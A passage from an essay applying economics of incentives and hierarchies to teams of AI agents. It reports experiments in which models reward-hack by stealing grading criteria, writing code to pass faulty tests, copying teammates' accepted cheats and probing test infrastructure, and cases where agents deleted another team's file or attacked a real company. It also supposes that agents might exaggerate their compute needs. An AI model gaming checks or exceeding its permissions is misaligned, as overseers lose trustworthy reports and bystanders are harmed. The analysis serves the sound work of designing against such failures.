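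All this evidence depends on measuring opportunities correctly, which is difficult because a division has no share price. Researchers generally use the Q of independent companies in the same industry instead. Toni Whited (2001) corrected for errors in Q and no longer found evidence of inefficient investment. Belén Villalonga (2004) used census data on business units rather than the segments that companies choose to report, and found that diversified firms traded at a premium, not a discount.

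These objections make it doubtful that conglomerates in general waste capital. They don't explain the ownership result as well, because errors in Q would have to be worse in companies whose executives own few shares. There is good evidence that headquarters moves money, but weaker evidence that it tends to move money in the wrong direction.

### Which premises hold for AI agents

Stein's argument depends on little more than a headquarters that can move resources and rank projects. An operator can move resources far more easily than a firm can. It can stop an agent and give its remaining tokens to another within seconds, whereas a company that closes a half-built factory loses most of what it spent.

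Scharfstein and Stein's explanation depends on managers enjoying large budgets and being able to leave for another job. Neither is true of sub-agents, so an orchestrator has no reason to bribe them with compute. The orchestrator does spend someone else's money, but it can't keep what it saves.

In the alternative version of the model, which is closer to what happens with AI agents, managers make themselves hard to replace by hiding information or keeping their accounts obscure. A long-running agent can become hard to replace without trying, because it builds up context that no other agent shares. A reader commenting on *Agent, Know Thyself!*, a post about the MarketBench experiments described below, argued that moving a task to another agent uses tokens and loses information, which gives the current agent an advantage. An operator may then keep giving compute to a poor approach to avoid switching.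 Keeping plans and intermediate results in shared files makes switching easier.

The political explanations become more relevant when the agents work for different people. Two departments of a company may each run their own agents on a shared budget. The agents don't have careers or outside offers, but the department heads do, and they could instruct their agents to exaggerate.

Training could also lead agents to request more compute than they need, even when they have no use for it outside their assigned tasks. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks but not for saving tokens, and lets it ask for a larger token budget. If the agent succeeds more often when it asks for more, training will reinforce asking for more. A developer could test this prediction by training two copies of a model, one with a penalty for using tokens and one without.

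### What agents know about their own chances

A market for compute or tasks can help only if the bidders know something useful. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) explains why with an example of two agents. Suppose completing a task is worth 10. The cheap agent costs 1 and can do half of all tasks, and the expensive one costs 3 and can do 80%. Whether one agent can do a task is independent of whether the other can. Always using the cheap agent earns 4 per task on average, while always using the expensive one or always running both earns 5.

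Now suppose each agent knows which tasks it can do and bids only on those. The cheap agent gets half the tasks, and the expensive one gets the tasks that only it can do:

0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 7.3.

The gain from bidding comes from what the agents know about individual tasks. If each agent knew only its average success rate, the operator could look up that rate and would learn nothing from the bids.

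Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether language models have this knowledge. They gave six models 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. Before attempting each task, a model estimated its chance of success and how many tokens it would need. Newer models have since replaced all six.

| Model | Average stated chance | Pass rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
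|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models' pass rates were between 75% and 81%, while their stated confidence ranged from 61% to 93%. Only the two Claude models forecast their results more accurately than a constant forecast of the average pass rate. Every model underestimated its token use, and Gemini's forecast was about 3% of the tokens it used.

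The last column comes from simulated auctions, in which a model never bid against another model. It got the task if its bid was below a random limit between $0 and $1. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated the bid from the model's own forecasts:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*,

where *p* is the stated chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failure. Leaving out token costs, a model that states 93% bids about $0.15 and one that states 63% bids about $1.17, which is above any possible limit. Forecasts varied from task to task, so GPT-5.2 still won a few auctions, but it lost most of the work it could have done. It earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 for a bidder that knew in advance which tasks GPT-5.2 would solve.

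Gemini was overconfident but still earned $0.303 per task, more than any other model, because it often won the bidding and usually succeeded. Its bids would do more harm if it competed directly with a model better suited to the task.

### A market against a central planner

Fradkin and Krishnan also built a system in which the six models did compete. For each of 50 tasks, every model submitted a price and an estimate of its chance of success, and the operator's software scored the bids. A model that failed a task couldn't try it again, so another model made the second attempt. The competing models solved 29 tasks between them, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone in the same system.

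To test whether the bidding had helped, they replaced it with a central router, in which GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks and assigned the models in a single call. The router solved 27 tasks, and a new run of the market solved 23. This suggests that the market had beaten GPT-5.2 because it could use several models, and that bidding was no better than central planning.

But the same market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in the other, so a gap of four between the market and the router could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no good reason to prefer the market, but it does not show that central planning is better.

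The market also used more compute, 5.82 million tokens compared with 4.37 million for GPT-5.2 alone. Some of the extra tokens went to second attempts, and some went to having several models read each task before work started. The compute used to read tasks and prepare bids resembles the effort that goes into influence activities in firms. Even honest bidders each have to prepare a bid, though only one is chosen.

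Better routing mattered less than better tools. With an interactive shell and the ability to run tests, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks. A router that always chose the right model under those conditions would have solved 42. In another run, with twice the time and a different set of tools, GPT-5.2 solved 35 tasks and used 321 million tokens, at least 55 times as many as the market used. Good forecasts of which tasks need such a method would still be useful, because an operator could use far fewer tokens by reserving it for those tasks.

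### Estimating the budget during a task

Forecasts might improve once an agent has started work. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two are newer than MarketBench's models but have also been superseded. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, searching the web, fixing software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse.

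Each agent first did its task without a budget limit. Lin and colleagues then showed the model the record of its own run up to each step and asked it to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible within the budget. They could check each answer against what the rest of the run had used.

In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated what they needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The models that were best at a task were not reliably the best at predicting how much they would need for it. On web searches, for example, Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's predicted ranges contained the amount actually needed more often (36.5% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Opus 4.7).

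On the same type of task, weaker models tended to be more optimistic than stronger ones. This matters for the example with 60 units of compute, where picking did worse than an equal split only if the weaker project looked better. Scharfstein and Stein's explanation for why that would happen depends on self-interested managers. With AI agents, it could happen simply because a weak model is less aware of what might go wrong.

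The estimates were still useful for stopping hopeless work. Ending each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings would have been largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, but it also most often declared a task impossible in runs that would have succeeded. Operators can also use much simpler forecasts. In the warehouse task, assuming that each remaining step would cost as much as the average step so far often predicted spending about as well as the models did.

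Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better estimates on the puzzles. Training on examples alone raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the amount was harder, and even after further training by reward, its ranges contained the right answer 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Training by reward without examples failed because the model either called every task impossible or exploited the scoring with invalid answers. On a different type of task, trained models earned only 17% to 36% of their score on the original one.

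### Exaggeration and honest error

These experiments don't show that AI agents exaggerate to get more compute. The models gained nothing from a high forecast in the BAGEN tests or in MarketBench's forecasting task, so their mistakes are more likely to be miscalibration, meaning their stated confidence doesn't match their results.

The AI agents also understated what they needed, whereas the managers Harris and Raviv describe ask for too much. Understating could still be strategic, as when a contractor quotes a low price to get a job and asks for more money later. The GPT models' low confidence is harder to explain as strategy, because it would have lost them work.

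An operator can test for exaggeration by asking an agent for the same forecast in two separate runs and telling it in only one of them that the answer will determine its budget. If the agent asks for more in that run, it is probably responding to the incentive. If both forecasts are equally wrong, it is probably miscalibrated. Some models adjusted their behavior closely to the payoffs in Malenfant's game, so a model that is honest when nothing is at stake may not be honest in an auction.

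Exaggeration and misjudgment have different remedies. To discourage exaggeration, the operator can use Harris and Raviv's approach of setting a basic limit and investigating some of the requests to exceed it. It can also charge agents for unused compute or score them on the whole system's results. These methods change what an agent gains by lying, but an agent that misjudges its own ability will make the same mistake under any of them.

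The remedy for miscalibration is better information. MarketBench gave each model a short summary of its record on other tasks, including its pass rate and how overconfident it had been. The models' forecasts improved, with the average squared error falling from 0.184 to 0.169. But average profit in the simulated auctions fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, because the summary contained nothing about the task being auctioned. An agent that states a 50% chance of success on every task and succeeds on half of them is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't use its answers to decide which tasks to give it.

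Correcting an agent's forecasts can also give it a reason to exaggerate. If an operator always subtracts 12 points from one model's stated confidence, and that model responds to incentives, it can add 12 points beforehand. A correction works best when the agent can't affect it or doesn't know about it.

### Weighting bids by track record

*Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Fradkin and Krishnan's own post about MarketBench, recommends combining a market with central planning. Agents would submit bids, and the operator would weight each bid by the agent's record.

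Their experimental market shows why this is needed. Its scoring formula subtracted a penalty for failure, multiplied by the agent's own stated chance of failing, 1 − *p*. To discourage overconfidence, the penalty rose with the agent's stated chance of success, *p*, in proportion to 0.5 + *p*. But the product (1 − *p*)(0.5 + *p*) is about 0.42 for an agent that states a 63% chance of success and only 0.10 for one that states 93%, so overconfidence reduced the expected penalty. If the operator had used each model's past pass rate for *p*, overstating confidence would not have helped.

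Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a labor market that does use records. In the main version, an agent's score for a job was proportional to

*q*^0.6 × *x*^(−0.4),

plus some random variation. Here *q* is the agent's reputation for that type of job, from 0 to 1, and *x* is its price as a share of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for the full budget beats an agent with a reputation of 0.5 unless the latter asks for less than about half.

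Reputations gave more weight to recent jobs. In one setup, each new result reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 15%. An agent with a long, perfect record would have a reputation of about 0.93 if the average for that type of job were 0.5. Three complete failures would then lower that reputation to about 0.60. Giving older results less weight suits AI agents because a developer may update the model at any time, and the old record would then describe a different model. Each reputation should therefore be tied to a particular version of a model with particular tools.

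The simulation also revealed some problems. AI agents can do many jobs at once, so those with the best reputations took a large share of the work. With only one type of job, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.70. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types of job, each with its own reputation. A better reputation didn't always bring more work, either. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly better reputation but took only 10.9%.

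Chiu and colleagues didn't test whether weighting bids by reputation improves work on real tasks, because their main experiments generated job results from simulated skills. MarketBench provides a little evidence. When MarketBench told each bidder to start from its past pass rate and raise its forecast only if the task looked unusually easy, the market solved 28 of 50 tasks, compared with 23 without that instruction and 27 for the router. Again, these differences could be due to chance.

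Track records help against both exaggeration and honest error, because the operator can discount an agent's claims without knowing why they are wrong. But a record of averages has the same weakness as the summaries that MarketBench gave its models. The models' pass rates differed by only about five percentage points, so those rates would give an operator little basis for choosing a model. The operator therefore has to keep separate records for narrow types of task, which leaves fewer results in each.

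An operator also learns little from the records of agents that rarely win. GPT-5.2 was as capable as Gemini on the MarketBench tasks but won only about one auction in twenty, so its record would have contained little evidence that its bids were too cautious. The operator can correct this by giving every agent some tasks regardless of its bid, or by testing agents separately. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, agents that chose to train took a test that updated their reputation.

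### Funding work in stages

An operator can avoid relying much on forecasts if it gives out compute in stages. In the first example, suppose it gives each agent 10 units, looks at the results and then gives the remaining 40 to the apparent winner. The trial yields 26 and the rest yields 44 + 16*r*, so the total is

70 + 16*r*.

If the operator could rank the approaches correctly only 60% of the time before the trial, giving everything to one at once would yield 80.4 on average. The staged plan yields 84.4 if the trial raises that accuracy to 90%, but only 79.6 if accuracy remains at 60%. The trial has to improve the ranking enough to make up for the 10 units that go to the worse approach.

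Staged funding suits AI agents better than it suits firms, because an operator can pause an agent and resume it later with little loss. It works best where early results predict later ones, as when a coding agent passes more and more tests. An approach to a mathematical proof may show no progress until the final step, so the operator could stop it too soon. In such cases, an equal split of compute may be better, at least until an agent finds something the operator can check.

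## Gaming the measures by which agents are judged

Track records and staged funding both rely on a measure of each agent's performance. If an agent can raise the measure without doing better work, the operator will give compute to the wrong agents. Raising a measure this way is called gaming when it happens in a firm. AI researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

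### When a bonus drives out other work

In the 1980s, some American reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect what the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom worked out when the opponents would be right.

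In their model, a worker divides attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that it can't. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

α = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of an extra unit of work on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *s* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose another lesson on test material is worth 10 and another class discussion is worth 16. If each extra test lesson displaces half a discussion, the best bonus is 2. If it displaces three quarters of a discussion, the formula gives −2, so the school should pay no bonus, however accurate the test is. If test lessons and discussions help each other, *s* is negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

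In Holmström and Milgrom's starkest case, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without care. The builder finds an hour spent on speed as burdensome as an hour spent on care. Any bonus for speed therefore draws all of the builder's attention away from care, so a fixed price is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people are willing to do some work without a bonus, because up to a point they don't mind working, and that they then divide their time as the employer asks.

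That assumption fits AI agents well. Training has taught them to follow instructions, so they do a good deal of unmeasured work without any reward for it. But if an agent with a limit on tokens or tool calls uses them all to get the tests to pass, it has none left to check whether the code is safe. Training creates a similar conflict, because it strengthens whatever raised the score, including habits that harm the rest of the work.

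Employers have alternatives to bonuses. Holmström and Milgrom find that a firm should restrict private business during working hours most strictly for employees whose work is hard to measure, because it can't use rewards to keep them focused on its work. They also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong rewards only in the first. An operator can do both with AI agents. It can make the test files read-only, and have one agent write code to pass the tests while another, which isn't scored on the tests, judges whether the code does what the user wanted.

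### A measure that is right only on average

George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) analyzes a measure that tends to rise with value, but not always. Suppose a support worker handles two equally common kinds of complaint. An hour spent on either kind adds $10 to the measured result, but only an hour spent on the first kind adds real value, also $10. Only the worker can tell the two kinds apart.

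If *h* hours on a complaint cost the worker *h*²/2 and the employer pays a share *b* of the measured result, the worker spends 10*b* hours on each. For one complaint of each kind, the total gain after subtracting the cost of the work is

100*b* − 100*b*².

A worker who receives the full measured value (*b* = 1) wastes so much time on pointless complaints that the gain is zero. The best share is one half, which yields a gain of 25, compared with 50 if the employer could tell useful complaints from pointless ones. A strong reward does harm here even though more measured output means more value on average. Holmström and Milgrom point out that this is a special case of their own model, since useful and pointless complaints amount to two tasks that the employer cannot tell apart.

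Workers can also manipulate the measure itself. In 1989, for example, a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a state test. To limit such manipulation, the employer has to lower the reward, which also reduces the real work that gets done.

### Targets that move, and pay that jumps

Gaming also depends on how a firm sets its targets. If it raises next year's target whenever a division beats this year's, managers have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) calculates its size. Suppose the firm raises the next target by a fraction λ of any excess, and the manager discounts later pay at a rate *r* per year. An extra unit of output earns a bonus *b* now but makes every later target harder to beat, so it is worth only

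*b* × *r* / (*r* + λ).

If *r* is 10% and λ is 40%, this is one fifth of the stated bonus.

Only someone who will still be there next year has this reason to hold back. A sub-agent that exists for one task has no such reason, but a company that supplies AI agents has one if its client cuts the price after every efficient job. An operator who bases each token budget on past use might also create a ratchet for long-running agents, if they have learned through training or memory that unspent tokens lead to smaller budgets.

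The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that firms should stop tying bonuses to budget targets. A manager who earns a bonus for meeting a target has a reason to argue for an easy one and then to shift sales and costs between years to meet it. Jensen wanted pay to rise in a straight line with results, so that each extra dollar of profit earns the same reward whatever the target is.

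Software salespeople usually earn a low percentage of sales up to a quota and much higher percentages beyond it, as Kwak (2014) explains in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. Suppose the rates are 2% on the first $1 million in a quarter and 10% after that. Two $1 million deals earn $40,000 in commission if they close in different quarters, and $120,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson would gladly offer the second customer a $100,000 discount to sign in the same quarter as the first, since this reduces the commission by only $10,000.

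Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured this at a large software vendor. The data covered close to 8,000 deals, averaging around $350,000, made by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each one, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned if the deal had closed a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount given to get the timing right. These discounts cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue, or roughly $200 million over the period.

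This doesn't prove that the vendor should have paid differently. Kwak notes that the scheme may have made people work harder, and that it may attract overconfident salespeople who expect to reach the top rates. A reader with 25 years in the industry objected that managers drive the discounts, because they press for deals at the end of each quarter and have to approve large price cuts. Such general pressure does exist. Paul Oyer's *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (1998) found that firms in many industries report more revenue at the end of their fiscal year and less at the start of the next. But Larkin's estimate compares deals by how much each salesperson stood to gain, and pressure on everyone doesn't explain differences between those deals.

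Managers also game the measures by which they themselves are judged. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied sales managers at 244 firms. Managers close to their own quota had an incentive to keep poor performers and lower those people's quotas, because even a weak salesperson adds something to the manager's total. Benson estimated that this incentive explained 13% to 15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers. An orchestrator scored only on whether the whole job passes could similarly lower its standards for sub-agents.

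Making a reward more powerful may lead to worse results. *The negative consequences of loss framed performance incentives* reports an experiment at 294 car dealerships, some of which received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. The threat of losing a bonus seems to have had sizable negative effects, partly by increasing the incentive for gaming, although the estimates are imprecise. The threat should have motivated the dealers more than an ordinary bonus, because people generally dislike losing money more than they like gaining it.

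### From gaming to reward hacking

A coding agent that has to pass every test faces an all-or-nothing target, since passing 19 tests out of 20 counts as failure. It can also reach that target in ways that a salesperson can't, and Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguish tampering with the program that calculates the score from getting at test answers that the agent is not supposed to see. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the problem to training. A model trained by reward can settle on unintended solutions that score well, unless developers design the tasks carefully.

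Baker's model closely fits AI training. A developer has a measure that usually rises with good work, an agent that sees cases where it doesn't, and a training process that optimizes strongly for the measure. None of this requires the agent to earn a wage or dislike effort, and some reward hacking takes more effort than honest work would. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the testing organization METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one early test, using elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria.

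The comparison between firms and AI systems is weaker for remedies. A firm can lower a bonus, but the operator of a trained model cannot reduce the rewards that shaped it. The operator can only change the instructions, the tools or the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how much instructions can help. The experiment gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, in which a model has to find hidden text by breaking into a simulated system. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models honestly solved only 26.1% of the exercises.

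A list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, and the models that still cheated shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Holmström and Milgrom's economic model predicts this shift, because discouraging one activity makes the alternatives relatively more attractive. MIRI describes a similar case in which Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub and their agents tried other commands.

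In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. All five models in its hacking tests cheated at least some of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Newer models have since replaced all the models in these tests.

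### How cheating passed from agent to agent

Economic models of gaming usually consider one worker and one employer, but AI agents often read each other's work, which may matter more. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Of these, 16,129 ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which newer models have since replaced.

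Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that any correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs or to interfere with the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could dishonestly add a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

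The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record and a sentence explaining acceptance | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
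| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always as rejected | 34% |

In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

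Adding one accepted cheat to the record then raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for the much older GPT-4.1. When the record held three accepted cheats, 68% of the Terra agents, 94% of the GPT-4.1 agents and every Luna agent cheated. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models.

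The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments. It followed the rule in every case, and all 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but cites another 2026 study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5. So the result may not hold for other Anthropic models or other kinds of cheating.

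Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when an automatic label marked it as failed. A reviewer agent approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw those cheats in the record cheated too.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Agents went on to a second problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%).

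### Networks and warnings

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When those honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% just after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbors were mostly neighbors of each other, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

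When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. In small teams with one cheater in the record and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

But the warning worked only if it appeared in the team chat before the system accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. When an honest agent instead left a note above its own code in the record, 78 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

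The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show how often one would arise in systems that companies use. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The cheating also did not always carry over, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem in the large networks.

### Incentives, norms and examples

Incentive theory explains why the agents cheated. The test rewarded the wrong answer, and telling agents that passing meant acceptance made that reward part of the task. Removing the sentence about acceptance resembles paying a builder a fixed price, in that the agents had less reason to try to pass the test. Nearly all of them then followed the instructions.

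The theory is less able to explain how cheating spreads, because a teammate's cheat doesn't change the rule or the test. An economist could reply that it changes what an agent knows, since an accepted cheat shows both how to pass and that nobody punishes it. This explains why agents copied accepted cheats most often. It does not easily explain why so many copied a cheat that a reviewer had just rejected, when the record showed that the agent who tried it had gained nothing.

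Vaid favors an explanation from social psychology, in which people are more likely to break a rule after they see others break it and get approval. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance of a cheat as their reason for copying it. Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of one open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to recognize statements that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 1 meant explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. However, the model is small and old, and the margins of error overlap.

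Some of Vaid's other results fit badly with the idea that agents follow a norm set by their peers. When a cheater recommended the method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. Agents copied a cheat almost as often when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when it presented it as a teammate's (84 of 84). Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, although a norm of honesty should have kept it down.

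Norms therefore explain the spread better than incentives do, but the approval that matters is mainly the grading system's, not other agents'. The rest is probably imitation, since language models readily continue patterns in their context and a cheat in the record gives them working code for a problem that honest code can't pass. That would explain why labels greatly changed the rate of copying but didn't reduce it to zero. To predict what groups of AI agents will do, economists need to consider what the agents have read as well as what they stand to gain.

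### Differences between models

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, shows how much the rate of cheating depends on the model. Its reward-hacking test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

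| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the best models is uncertain, but errors of this size could not explain the gap between 1% and 60%.

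All 20 models faced the same scenarios, so different rewards can't explain these results. The results reflect what each model learned in training, which makes this a problem of adverse selection more than of moral hazard. Choosing a different model may therefore reduce cheating far more than rewriting the scoring. Cheating can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to beat a cybersecurity test attacked a real company.

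A model that rarely cheats in such a test may still cheat often in a team. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, which would put it near the top of the table, but in 94% after it had seen an accepted cheat. The result for Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments is more reassuring, although a model that cheats 2% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of completing 84 runs without cheating. Before using a model in a team, an operator should test it while it can see other agents' graded work, including some produced by cheating.

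### What a shared record should show

Vaid advises operators to label work as accepted only after it has passed tests hidden from the agents. This would help against code written only for the visible tests. It would not necessarily catch the cheats in Vaid's experiments, because a program can return the wrong answer for one input and be correct for all others. A hidden test would catch such a cheat only if it included that input with the right answer, and then someone would probably have noticed the fault already. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests improved detection of reward hacking only slightly, while an AI judge that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. An operator should use both and withhold the label until both have finished.

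Once a reviewer has rejected a cheat, the operator should also remove it from the record that other agents read. Vaid did not test this, but it is a reasonable inference because agents rarely cheated when the record was empty or showed only honest work, unless the instructions explained how to get accepted. The operator should keep the removed code in a separate log that the agents can't open, so that auditors still have evidence of how often agents cheat and which ones do.

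If a cheat has already gained acceptance, reversing the label is not enough. The line about an audit also said that the cheater had been penalized, and 68% of agents still copied the cheat. The operator should replace the code with a short notice in the team chat that names the faulty test and restates the rule. Agents that have already read the cheat may also need replacing, since the habit stayed with them on the next problem but mostly did not pass to a fresh agent through notes. Replacing them loses the rest of their context, so it is worth doing mainly when the next task has tests that an agent could exploit.

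The record should also distinguish honest failures from other failures. In Vaid's experiments, the automatic labels marked correct code as rejected because it failed the faulty test. Every honest agent therefore looked like a failure to its teammates, and seeing teammates fail itself increased cheating. An operator could add a third label for agents that report a fault in the test, and count a confirmed report as a completed task. Agents would then have a reason to report faults, and their teammates would see honest agents succeed. But agents might also report sound tests as faulty to avoid hard problems, so someone has to check the reports before giving credit.

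## Reports that pass up through layers

An operator can keep bad examples out of a shared record only if it knows what its agents did. In a large system, it learns most of this from reports. A sub-agent reports to the agent that leads its group, which reports to an orchestrator, which reports to a person, and each agent leaves something out. Economists first studied this problem as a possible limit on how large a firm can grow.

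### Losses that multiply

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, assumed that each supervisor has *s* subordinates, a number called the span of control, and that each layer carries out only a fraction *a* of what the layer above intends. With *n* layers below the top, the bottom layer has *s*^*n* production workers, who get as much done as

(*a* × *s*)^*n*

workers would under perfect control. If *a* is 0.9, *s* is 10 and *n* is 4, the firm has 10,000 production workers and the output of 6,561. It loses more than a third of their work, although no layer loses more than a tenth.

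Suppose everyone below the top earns 1 and a fully effective worker produces goods worth 2. Adding layers is profitable at first.

| Layers below the top | Staff | Effective workers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,110 | 729 | 348 |
| 4 | 11,110 | 6,561 | 2,012 |
| 5 | 111,110 | 59,049 | 6,988 |
| 6 | 1,111,110 | 531,441 | −48,228 |

This firm should stop at five layers. With no loss of control it could grow forever.

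A wider span would need fewer layers, but a supervisor with more subordinates has less time for each. In one version of the model, *a* equals e^(−*ks*²), where *k* measures how quickly control weakens as the span grows. If a span of 10 keeps 90%, a span of 5 keeps 97.4%. Six layers with a span of 5 would give the firm 15,625 production workers working at 85% of their potential, compared with 66% for four layers with a span of 10. But the firm would need one manager for every four production workers instead of one for every nine. In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, Mookherjee (2009) notes that Williamson's conclusions about the best span seem to depend on this particular formula.

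Mookherjee mainly criticizes the model for not explaining why control weakens. Williamson pointed to psychology experiments in which a message lost information as it passed along a chain of people, even though each person was satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Managers may also distort information on purpose, but the formal model includes no such motive.

### Whether the loss is inevitable

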